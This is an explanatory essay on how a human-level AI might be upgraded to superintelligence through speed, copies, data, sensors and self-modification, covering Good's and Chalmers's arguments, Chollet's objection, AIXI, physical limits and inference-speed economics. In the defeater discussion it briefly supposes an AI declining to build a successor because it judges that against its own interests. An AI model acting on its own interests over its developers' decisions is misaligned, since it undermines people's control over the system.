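# How a human-level AI could be upgraded to superhuman capability

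## What is a human-level AI, and what would make it superhuman?

Human-level AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI) by researchers, is a computer system about as capable as a typical person across most kinds of thinking work. Superhuman AI, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is a system that far exceeds people across nearly all of them. Nobody has built an ASI, and people disagree about how near AGI is. Speculation about how AGI could lead to ASI goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would leave human intelligence far behind. Such a progression is plausible largely because a human-level AI would be software. Its owners could run it faster, copy it, train it on more data, connect it to more sensors, or have it improve its own design, none of which can be done with a person to nearly the same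 degree.

### Where the two thresholds lie

Some of the disagreement about AGI is about what the term means. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats it as a family of related concepts. Some definitions compare the machine with typical practitioners of a job, and stricter ones compare it with experts in each field. A related term, transformative AI, is defined by its impact instead, as AI that changes the economy or society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

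*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is roughly as intelligent as one person, meaning that it reaches the human median on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must outperform large groups of experts on virtually every task that people care about. Systems that excel in only one field, such as AlphaGo (which plays the board game Go) and AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins), do not qualify as ASI.

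One proposed bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, using the technology and books of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than this group, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The group is about the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. Its tools are limited to those of 2010 because, with unlimited tools, the experts could spend the decade building a superintelligence and then give it the problem.

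This test is stricter than the top level of a well-known scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces. That level, "Superhuman", means outperforming 100% of humans. A system could outperform every individual alive and still do worse than a well-run institute. Genewein and colleagues set the bar at groups because an ASI may itself consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and because they wanted to avoid defining where an individual ends and a group begins. Many levels of capability fall between their two thresholds. For instance, they grant that a system at expert level in a broad range of fields, but above it in none, would arguably already be a kind of superintelligence.

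They also treat the thresholds as loose, because they think of intelligence as a continuum. This idea is formalized in the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's weighted average performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose. A task whose shortest complete description takes K bits gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus K, so simpler tasks count more. Nobody can calculate the score for a real system, but it is useful here because it shows that "more intelligent than a human" can have a meaning that isn't limited to the things humans happen to be good at.

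### How developers make and run a model

The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple, connected calculating units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that represents its strength. The network takes in numbers that represent text or an image. Each layer combines the numbers it receives according to its weights and passes the results to the next layer, until the last one produces an answer. A large model has many billions of weights. Training sets them automatically, and they hold what the model has learned.

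The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how AI models are trained in stages. In pre-training, developers train the model on an immense collection of examples, much of it from the internet. With text, the model predicts the next fragment of a word. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the right answer slightly more likely. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but is not yet much use as an assistant.

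Post-training makes the model useful. Developers can train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score may reflect which answers people preferred, or it may come from a check that a computer can make alone, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers call the second kind a verifiable reward. They can easily repeat such checks millions of times, and they don't need a person who could have done the task.

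Running the finished model to do work is called inference. The weights ordinarily stay fixed during inference, but performance still depends on how much computation the model does, because developers have trained recent models to write out intermediate reasoning (a "chain of thought") before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each clue, and correctly chose the coffee bean.

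A scaffold is ordinary software that surrounds the model and gives it tools, memory and instructions. It might include a web browser, a place to run code, and a file of notes that the model can reread. With a scaffold, a model can pursue a goal over many steps, and people then call it an agent. Each running process is a copy, or instance. Because the weights are a large file, the number of copies that can run from them at once is limited only by the available chips.

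Training and inference both use compute, the amount of calculation, which engineers count in arithmetic operations. A raw count leaves out improvements in algorithms. If a researcher finds a method that reaches the same performance with a third of the operations, each chip can do the work of three. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying compute by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Genewein and colleagues split its growth into three factors that multiply together: calculation per dollar, dollars spent, and algorithmic efficiency. A laboratory that spends twice as much, on chips that deliver 1.5 times as much calculation per dollar, with algorithms three times as efficient, has nine times the effective compute it had before (2 × 1.5 × 3). Genewein and colleagues decline to give a definite answer on how much extra ability such an increase would produce.

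### Why "human-level" is an uneven target

People who are good at one mental task tend to be decent at others, so a description like "as clever as a graduate student" is much more informative about a person than about a machine. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a profile of ten faculties instead of a single score. The faculties include perception, memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition. For each one, the profile shows what share of a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education the system outperforms. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample on every faculty, while a system below the median on even one would probably struggle with some real work.

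Present AI systems are much better at some tasks than others. In 2026 they helped mathematicians make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns how fluids move. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions that result and then tests 18 models on simpler questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer a question and its close variants correctly every time. Of all the wrong answers, 73% concerned what was in an image. The exam kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong in an earlier trial, so the results show where models fail but exaggerate how often they fail in ordinary use.

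Counting seems to be a particular weakness. *HumanSightBench*, a test of visual perception, had eight models attempt each item three times, and *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that 61.8% of the counting items defeated all eight on every attempt. (GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model that joined the test later, was not among the eight.)

AI models do better than people on some tasks and worse on others, and which tasks these are differs from model to model. *HumanVQA* (2026) compared models with people on the same questions about images. Every model got between 32 and 71 items right that people missed. About half of the 518 items that nearly everyone found easy were missed by at least one of eleven strong models, but only two were missed by nine or more. So each model has its own gaps in what it can see. Models' strengths also differ on harder work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks,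 but not on software engineering* found that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at programming.

Suppose an AI system outperforms 99% of people on seven faculties but only 20% on the other three, and its developers work on those three. When the last of them reaches the human median, the other seven will be at least as strong as before, provided that fixing the weak faculties hasn't weakened the strong ones. The first system to match people in every faculty would therefore surpass them in many of them, as Genewein and colleagues also expect. An AI that resembles an average person in every respect may never exist.

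How weak a model's weakest faculties are depends partly on whether tools count. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the term "capability contortions" for using a strength to cover a weakness, as when a model with poor long-term memory looks things up in a database, and argues that such workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, tools included, though they concede that this is a little like calling a person more intelligent because she has a calculator. Their test is surely the better one for judging what a system can get done, since the model will have its tools at work too. But brittleness is still a concern, because a model can have the ability it needs and fail to use it. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) points out that competent adults notice their own failures and change their approach, and describes a model that kept failing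 at a chess task even though it could have written a few lines of code to check its proposed positions.

### One researcher, and five ways to upgrade it

The upgrades are easier to compare from a fixed starting point, which here is an AI as good as one competent human researcher at every kind of thinking work. It can read a literature, plan a study, write the code, analyse the results and write them up about as well and as fast as a capable professional. This breadth already makes it a little unusual, since hardly anyone is competent in biology, economics and chip design at once. It is somewhat above Genewein and colleagues' AGI, which they set at the level of a median adult, and very far below their ASI.

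Nobody had demonstrated a human-level AI by late 2026. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models the regular work of their own research group, Epoch AI, including planning research projects, and graded it as they would a colleague's. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models, including the successors of those two, met the standard for an employee. Both evaluations are one small organisation's work, and others are more impressed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

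If "tens of thousands" of experts means 20,000, ten years of their work comes to 200,000 working years, and an ASI should beat that in about one year. The example system does one working year per year. Even if research divided perfectly among workers and competent work added up to expert work (neither is true), the system would need to become 200,000 times as productive to be an ASI.

A human-level AI could become superhuman in three ways, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, however long they take; the usual comparison is with the gap between humans and other animals. Speed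 and numbers are easy to confuse. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of online reading group notes summarising Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. A person who ran ten times as fast would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching together would find it only a bit sooner than one. Quality is the hardest to predict. Writing for the website Edge, Bostrom suggested that better architectures and learning algorithms might matter even more than processing power and memory.

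Five upgrades could move the example system in these directions:

- Speed. Faster chips, or more efficient code, let one copy finish a year's research in a month. This leads straight to speed superintelligence.
- Copies. The owner runs the same weights many times over and divides the work among the copies. The result is a collective superintelligence, if the copies can coordinate.
- Data. Further training, on more examples or on problems with verifiable rewards, could give the system skills that no researcher has. That is a route to quality.
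- Sensors. Cameras, instruments and robot bodies would let it observe and try things that never appear in text. They mostly serve quality too, by way of the data they bring in.
- Self-modification. The system changes its own scaffold, weights, training process or hardware design, or those of its successor. A change that makes it cheaper to run yields more speed or more copies, and a better learning method yields quality.

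Bostrom thought that any one of the three forms could eventually produce the other two. A fast enough researcher, for example, would have time to work out how to build a cleverer one.

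## Why might AI not stop at human level?

Human intelligence is a natural benchmark for AI, but it would be an odd coincidence if it were also the limit of what machines could do. Several writers have tried to turn this intuition into an argument with explicit premises, which makes it easier to see where it could fail.

### Good's argument, and the steps it leaves out

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. With one unstated premise filled in (the third), his argument runs:

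1. An ultraintelligent machine would be far better than people at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. People will have designed the first ultraintelligent machine.
4. So that machine, being a better designer than they are, could design a machine better than itself, and its successor could do the same.

I. J. Good argued that a machine far more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". His argument doesn't explain how a human-level AI would become that intelligent in the first place. An AI as good as one competent researcher would design machines about as well as one of its builders could.

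The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing steps. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

1. AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
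3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

Each step holds only if no "defeater", such as a war or a ban, prevents it. "Before long" here means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument allows for a slow transition or a fast one.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain appears to be a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. Anyone who asks what happens after human-level AI has already granted this premise, so the other two matter more.

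### Would the method that produced human-level AI extend further?

Chalmers supports the second premise with the idea of an extendible method. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to make more intelligent ones. If such a method produces AI, its users will soon extend it to produce AI+.

Some methods of creating human-level intelligence can't be extended to go beyond it. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence all the time, but parents can't improve the process to produce geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because beyond a certain point, greater accuracy only makes the emulation more like the original brain. Chalmers thought machine learning was more promising, because developers can improve the learning algorithm and continue the training.

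The leading models of 2026 are products of machine learning, but their pre-training resembles emulation in that it teaches them to predict what people write. A model that perfectly predicted a competent researcher's writing would write what that researcher writes, and more accurate prediction would not make it better at research. If the example system was trained by imitation alone, the method used to build it might not be extendible in Chalmers's sense.

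Training AI to imitate people may hold it near human level, but developers no longer rely on imitation alone. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards reinforces answers that pass a check, whether or not a person would have given them. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which often use artificial reinforcement-learning tasks and carefully chosen data, have started to overtake general pre-training as the largest use of compute. Developers can extend this reinforcement learning for as long as they can find harder tasks and check the answers. It is much less certain that the resulting skill will carry over to work that computers can't check.

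The owner could also leave the system's abilities alone and run it faster or in more copies. Chalmers would not count a faster system as AI+, because he stipulates that speed alone adds no intelligence. Genewein and colleagues judge a system by what it and its copies get done. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level instances, each running orders of magnitude faster, would amount to superintelligence, even though they take seriously the possibility that models trained on human concepts cannot form new ones.

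Falling computing costs make it unlikely that a human-level AI would remain a single copy for long. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload to a quarter or less of the previous year's. If that continued, a budget that runs one copy of the example researcher would run at least four copies after one year and at least 1,024 (4⁵) after five. The case for going beyond human level is therefore stronger for speed and number of copies, which require no new discovery about intelligence, than for quality.

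### What could break the chain

The third premise is Good's argument again, now starting from a system only slightly better than its makers. It depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This could fail if, for example, a 10% improvement enabled only a 5% improvement in the next system and 2.5% in the one after. The successors would then stay far below AI++.

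Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he expects small gains in ability to produce large gains in design. His example is Alan Turing, who was only modestly better at design than an average human but designed a computer, while the average human designed nothing important. The example is not very convincing, because Turing also built on generations of mathematics and other people's engineering.

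Two further structural obstacles would stop the process earlier. Human intelligence might already be near the highest possible level, or it might be just too low to create anything higher. Chalmers finds the first implausible because evolution would have to have reached the upper limit only recently. There are also mundane reasons why brains are no bigger, such as the size of the skull and the energy that brain tissue consumes, and neither restricts a data centre. Both are in the list of digital advantages in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

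Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents people or machines from using an ability they already have to create intelligent systems. He doesn't include everything that might prevent superintelligence, since the conclusion would then be nearly trivial. For instance, a ceiling on intelligence just above the human level would make a premise false rather than count as a defeater.

Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational. People may decide not to build more capable systems, or governments may forbid it. An AI+ might also decline to build a successor because its designers made it that way or because it concludes that a successor would be against its interests. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely, though far from certain. Cadets and staff he spoke with at the US military academy at West Point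 doubted that the government would try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

### Lists of digital advantages

Chalmers's argument is abstract. Other writers have listed the particular ways in which software has an advantage over a brain. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, groups them into better hardware, self-improvement, co-operation, and freedom from human handicaps such as biased reasoning. Bostrom names five advantages in hardware and five in software. The list by Genewein and colleagues has six items, all of which grow as computers improve. Sorted by the five upgrades, the lists look like this:

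| Upgrade | Sotala | Bostrom, in AI Impacts | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Faster step-by-step processing | Faster computing elements; faster internal communication | Faster internal processing; ability to move to better computers |
| Copies | Copyability; perfect co-operation; better communication | Duplicability; shared goals | Lossless replication, including memories |
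| Data | Transfer of skills between minds | Storage capacity; memory sharing | Larger working memory; sharing of learning experiences |
| Sensors | New senses, designed for particular domains | Millions of added sensors | Faster input and output, given suitable sensors |
| Self-modification | Better algorithms; new mental modules; adjustable motivation | Editability; new modules and algorithms | Not on the list (a separate route to ASI) |

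The sorting is rough, and some items, such as Bostrom's "number of computational elements", fit poorly. A larger network could be cleverer as well as faster, but its developers would have to train it, so enlarging it involves both data and a change of design.

All three lists include speed, copying and some way of sharing what one copy has learned. Copying is the clearest difference between digital minds and people. Sotala notes that a person needs two or three decades of upbringing before doing productive work, while a copied digital mind needs only hardware. Bostrom imagines a billion copies that synchronise their memories, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour.

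Sensors get less attention, although Sotala borrows an unusual suggestion from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a "codic cortex", which would be a sense for computer code. Just as human vision recognises an object as blue under yellow or red light, a codic cortex would recognise that two differently written programs do the same thing.

Sotala also warns that nearly all the advantages beyond hardware and copying depend on how easy digital minds are to modify. In 2012 it was reasonable to imagine an AI that could read its own design documents and replace a poor algorithm with a better one. That works for the scaffold of a present-day agent, which is ordinary software, but less well for the model, whose abilities lie in billions of weights that nobody wrote by hand. Some of the listed advantages are therefore closer to existing technology than others. Copying a model is routine, but moving one of its skills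 into a different model is not.

### Chollet's objection: intelligence needs a world

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, rejects the view of intelligence behind these arguments. In his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", he argued that a brain is only one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary that the environment is now the bottleneck and that human intelligence lies largely in civilisation, not in the brain. If so, improving the brain alone would achieve little.

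The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published a detailed response, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). It disputes, among other things, Chollet's claim that general intelligence does not exist. Chollet based this claim on the "no free lunch" theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance when its performance is averaged over all possible problems.

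Most possible problems, however, have no pattern at all, and the real world is full of patterns. Suppose that several predictors must guess the next toss of a coin that may be biased. One of them always gives heads a probability of 73%. This is ideal for one particular coin and bad for most others. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession, which, after M heads and N tails, gives heads a probability of

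(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Laplace's rule starts by giving heads a probability of one half, and after four heads in a row it gives tails a probability of 1/6. Within a few hundred tosses it does about as well as the first predictor on the coin that suits that predictor best, and it can learn any other bias too. But if the tosses repeat the cycle heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on 1/3 for heads, while a person would spot the cycle and predict nearly every toss. None of the three can beat chance on a fair coin, yet each is plainly more general than the one before. The idea of an AI that is more general than a human makes sense in the same way.

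Chollet's other examples are harder to dismiss. Children who grow up without human contact do not develop normal human intelligence, and a human brain in an octopus's body might never learn to use its eight arms. MIRI replies that evolution had no reason to prepare brains for conditions that almost never occurred. Even if those brains fail, someone might still be able to design one that copes. People also learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, which their ancestors never did.

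MIRI's main evidence about culture comes from Go. Human masters learn from a long tradition of recorded games and from stronger players. AlphaGo started by learning from such games, but its successor AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and far surpassed people after three days of playing against itself. This shows that a machine can do without one rich human tradition, but not that it could do without the rest. The rules of Go provide a complete environment and an infallible way to tell who won, and a field like chemistry has neither.

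The example researcher could draw on human culture by reading what people have written and using their tools, and its copies could add to both. Genewein and colleagues think that the culture of such systems might eventually develop much faster than human culture, which has to pass through slow speech and writing. If Chollet is right that most intelligence lies outside the brain, that is a reason to expect more from many connected copies than from one brilliant copy. His point about bottlenecks still applies to anything the copies have to learn from the physical world.

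A related criticism concerns the word "general". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) questions whether even humans are truly general and argues that AI should specialise. Chalmers anticipated this kind of doubt by restating his argument without the concept of intelligence. The restated argument requires a single ability, in his example programming, that helps a system create other systems with more of that ability. It also requires other abilities that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, to improve along with the first. They may not, and a system could become extremely good at programming while remaining ordinary at biology. Present models already have uneven abilities, so this is more than a theoretical possibility.

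### AIXI, the best possible learner

The series of coin predictors ends with one that uses every program that could have produced the tosses so far, giving the most weight to the shortest. This method is called Solomonoff induction, after Ray Solomonoff. Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, AIXI, uses the same principle to choose actions as well as make predictions.

AIXI starts with every environment that a computer program could simulate, including how each one responds to actions and gives rewards. It favours simpler environments by the same weighting as the Legg-Hutter score, so one that takes 10 bits to describe starts out 1,024 times as likely as one that takes 20. After each observation, AIXI updates the probabilities and picks the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all the environments. It needs no separate rule for exploration, because it tries unfamiliar actions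 whenever the information is likely to increase later rewards, and stops when it has enough information.

With this weighting, no agent can beat AIXI on average across all these environments, so AIXI gets the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. A specialised program may still beat it on a particular task, much as the 73% predictor wins the opening rounds with its own coin.

Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, and no general procedure can identify which of them never finish running. Engineers can approximate AIXI by considering only short programs and stopping each one after a time limit. But the number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit of length, so doubling the compute extends a brute-force search by only about one bit. More efficient approximations exist, but they are still impractical for large problems.

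Genewein and colleagues still see a loose connection between AIXI and present AI. A model that learns to predict a huge and varied body of text has to find compact regularities in it, so they regard pre-training as a rough, feasible approximation of AIXI's predictive half. They take this as some reason to think that the current approach could go well past human level, but admit that the argument is neither complete nor conclusive. AIXI shows that the scale of intelligence extends far above any practical system, but not what resources the next step up would require.

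It also helps answer a later version of Chollet's objection. In a post that Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet calls intelligence a conversion ratio with an upper bound. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, where at some point the ball is so round that further work hardly matters. Towell agrees that intelligence isn't a single quantity like height, but calls the post mostly wrong. Chollet seems right that a bound exists, since no learner can get more out of its observations, on average, than the ideal one. How close people come to that bound is unknown. A bound on learning from a given set of observations also doesn't limit how fast a system runs, how many copies of it there are, or how much they observe.

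### Limits that no upgrade removes

Physics sets the outermost limits. Signals cannot travel faster than light, erasing information uses energy, and a finite region with finite energy can hold only so much information. These limits are far beyond human level. Sotala cites a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that a one-kilogram, one-litre computer made of ordinary matter could perform at most about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. That is roughly a million billion times Sotala's highest figure for emulating a human brain, 10²⁵.

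Existing hardware already leaves some room for thinking faster than humans do. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which fire at most about a hundred times a second. Even if it took a thousand switches in a row to do the work of one neural spike, a machine could think 10,000 times as fast as a person. This comparison illustrates what physics permits and doesn't predict the speed of any actual model.

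Some problems stay hard at any realistic computing speed. If a method for planning a delivery route takes twice as much work for each added stop, a computer a million times as fast could handle only about 20 more stops in the same time, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Better methods help more than faster chips here, and finding a good approximate answer often takes little computation even when the perfect one is out of reach. Mathematicians also don't know exactly which problems are hard. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve certain logic puzzles. Other limits are absolute. For example, no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop.

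Chaotic systems such as the weather limit prediction in a different way, because tiny errors in the initial measurements grow until they make the forecast useless. If the error doubled every day, instruments a thousand times as precise would extend the useful forecast by only about ten days, and no amount of reasoning could replace the missing measurements. Economies and living bodies are also hard to simulate precisely, which is why researchers run experiments on them.

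Genewein and colleagues point out that we can't tell from any of these limits whether a superintelligence could, say, cure ageing. That depends on biological details nobody knows yet, and discovering them takes time in the laboratory. If cells need a week to grow, a researcher who thinks a thousand times as fast still has to wait a week.

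## What would running the system faster achieve?

A sped-up version of the example researcher has the same weights and knowledge and makes the same mistakes, but it finishes its thinking sooner. How much this helps depends on how fast engineers can make a model run and how much of a research project consists of thinking.

### Neurons and processors

A passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, reproduced by AI Impacts, gives speeds of 200 Hz for a neuron and 2 billion Hz (2 GHz) for a microprocessor, a ratio of ten million. If that ratio carried over to thinking, the example researcher could do a year's work in about three seconds.

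The speed advantage of chips over neurons doesn't give an AI an equal advantage in thinking speed, because one step of thinking takes a great many operations. Brains make up for slow neurons by using billions of them at once, and Bostrom notes that anything a brain does in under a second can involve at most about a hundred sequential steps. A language model writes its text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, it does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every weight. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs about 140 billion operations per token, which would take 70 seconds on a processor that did one operation per cycle at 2 GHz. AI chips produce dozens of tokens a second only because they also do a huge number of operations at once.

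The full ratio matters more for work made up of many simple steps in a fixed order, such as a long calculation. A model can write a program for this work and run it on an ordinary processor, but a person with a computer can do the same, so the model gains little advantage.

### What limits a model's output speed

To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from its memory. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculates how long this and the other steps take. In the simplest case, one chip serves a batch of b users at the same time, and the time per token is whichever of these is larger:

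- time to read the weights = (bytes per weight × number of weights) / memory speed
- time to do the arithmetic = (2 × number of weights × b) / arithmetic speed

The Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can read 3.3 trillion bytes a second and do 2,000 trillion low-precision operations a second. For each token from a model with 70 billion one-byte weights, reading the weights takes about 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one user takes only 0.07 milliseconds. So the chip can give that user at most about 47 tokens a second, and its arithmetic units are idle nearly all the time.

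Providers therefore serve many users together, so that a chip can use each weight it fetches for everyone in the batch. In this example, about 300 users could share each fetch before the arithmetic took longer than the fetching. The limit is lower in practice because each user's own text also takes up memory and adds network traffic. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency and TCO* describes the resulting trade-off as a choice of two from "fast, big, or cheap".

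Running a model faster can cost much more per token. In Erdil's fuller model, eight H100s could run Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, at 61 tokens a second for each of 58 users, for $1.31 per million tokens. The highest possible speed is 122 tokens a second, with 48 chips serving a single user. At the same rental price per chip, that would cost about $220 per million tokens, roughly 170 times as much for twice the speed. This is the extreme case, since a few more users would split the cost and hardly slow the chips. Actual customers pay smaller premiums. Willison's *16 posts tagged “llm-performance”* reports that Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6 at 2.5 times the speed for six times the normal price.

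Adding chips speeds up a model only up to a point, because some steps must run in order. Chips can split the model's weights between them and read their shares simultaneously, but each layer of the network needs the previous layer's result. A standard layer contains four multiplications that run one after another, and the chips have to combine their results after each one. A model with 80 layers therefore needs 320 exchanges per token. With Nvidia's usual software, each exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds, so all 320 take at least about 2.2 milliseconds. That limits the model to about 460 tokens a second, even if everything else is instantaneous. Each exchange also takes longer as chips are added, so beyond a certain number, extra chips make the model slower.

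Speculative decoding gets around part of this limit. A small, quick model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. It accepts or rejects each one by a rule that leaves the probabilities of the final text exactly as they would have been without the small model. If each token has an 80% chance of acceptance, a draft of five yields on average

(1 − 0.8⁵) / (1 − 0.8) ≈ 3.4 tokens per pass.

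Drafting also takes time, and Erdil finds that the overall speed can roughly double. Even so, in his model the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 reaches a maximum of 189 tokens a second, on 24 H100s.

Two of Erdil's rules of thumb matter for the example researcher. First, speed falls with the square root of the number of weights, at least for models that use all their weights on every token. A model 100 times as large would run a tenth as fast, so if human-level ability takes a much larger model, the first such system could be rather slow. Second, each new generation of Nvidia chips raised the speed available at a given cost per token by only about 25%. At that rate, a tenfold speed-up would take about ten generations. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of a fixed workload falls much faster than speed rises, so ordinary progress in computing makes it easier to run more copies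 than to run one copy faster.

### How fast models ran in 2026

Specialised chips can run some models several times faster. Cerebras makes each of its chips from a whole wafer of silicon, which other manufacturers cut into many chips. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) explains that each wafer holds 44 gigabytes of memory right beside the arithmetic units. The model's weights stay in this memory while tokens flow through layers spread across several wafers. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, could produce up to 750 tokens a second on this hardware, up to 14 times its standard speed. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* reports 981 tokens a second for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6, nearly seven times the speed of the next-fastest provider.

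Smaller models run even faster. One of Willison's examples, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, is a smaller version of an OpenAI coding model and generates over 1,200 tokens a second. The start-up Taalas reached 17,000 tokens a second by building Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, directly into a chip, though it had to store the model's weights at very low precision. Google's DiffusionGemma instead drafts a whole passage at once and refines it in several rounds, generating 500 tokens a second or more.

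Most users get much lower speeds. *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, a comparison by the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, lists 66 tokens a second for the first model and 69 for the second at their highest effort settings. The table converts these speeds to words, at three quarters of an English word per token, and compares them with round figures for human speeds.

| Writer or reader | Tokens per second | Words per minute (approximate) |
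|---|---|---|
| Person typing | – | 40 |
| Person speaking | – | 150 |
| Person reading | – | 240 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 | 66–69 | 3,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast mode | up to 750 | 34,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | 981 | 44,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on a Taalas chip | 17,000 | 765,000 |

An ordinary leading model writes about 12 times as fast as a person reads and 75 times as fast as a person types. According to Epoch AI, developers once considered a model fast enough if it kept up with a human reader, but this standard became obsolete when models started to work as agents, since nobody reads most of what an agent writes. Models read faster than they write because they can process all the words of an existing document in parallel. Genewein and colleagues note that a model can read several books in seconds.

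These ratios exaggerate how much faster the models think. People do much of their thinking without words, and a model may write thousands of tokens to reach a conclusion that an expert sees at once. The time a system takes to finish a whole task is a better measure.

### Faster thinking and longer thinking

A faster model produces the same reasoning in less time. A model can also write a longer chain of thought, which takes more time but may improve the answer. Developers let users set a model's level of effort, so the two effects are easy to separate. Artificial Analysis scored both leading models at five levels of effort on an index of ten tests, which include office work, programming and scientific problems, and measured the wait before the first token of the answer.

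| Effort | GPT-6 Astra: score | GPT-6 Astra: wait | Claude Fable 5.1: score | Claude Fable 5.1: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 46 | 2.4 s | 47 | 2.1 s |
| Medium | 50 | 4.7 s | 49 | 3.2 s |
| High | 51 | 64 s | 51 | 19 s |
| Extra high | 52 | 147 s | 53 | 84 s |
| Maximum | 53 | 265 s | 53 | 191 s |

GPT-6 Astra gained four points from the first two extra seconds and only three from the next 260. For Claude Fable 5.1, the last step more than doubled the wait but did not change the overall score, as the model gained two points in strategy and operations and lost one in law. The pattern is similar for whole tasks. On another version of the index, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model 55 points at 9.4 minutes a task and 57 at 19.2 minutes.

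Extra reasoning probably helps most when a model can think of several possible answers and check them, as with the riddle about the coffee bean. It can't supply a fact the model never learned, and it may not fix a plan that was wrong from the start.

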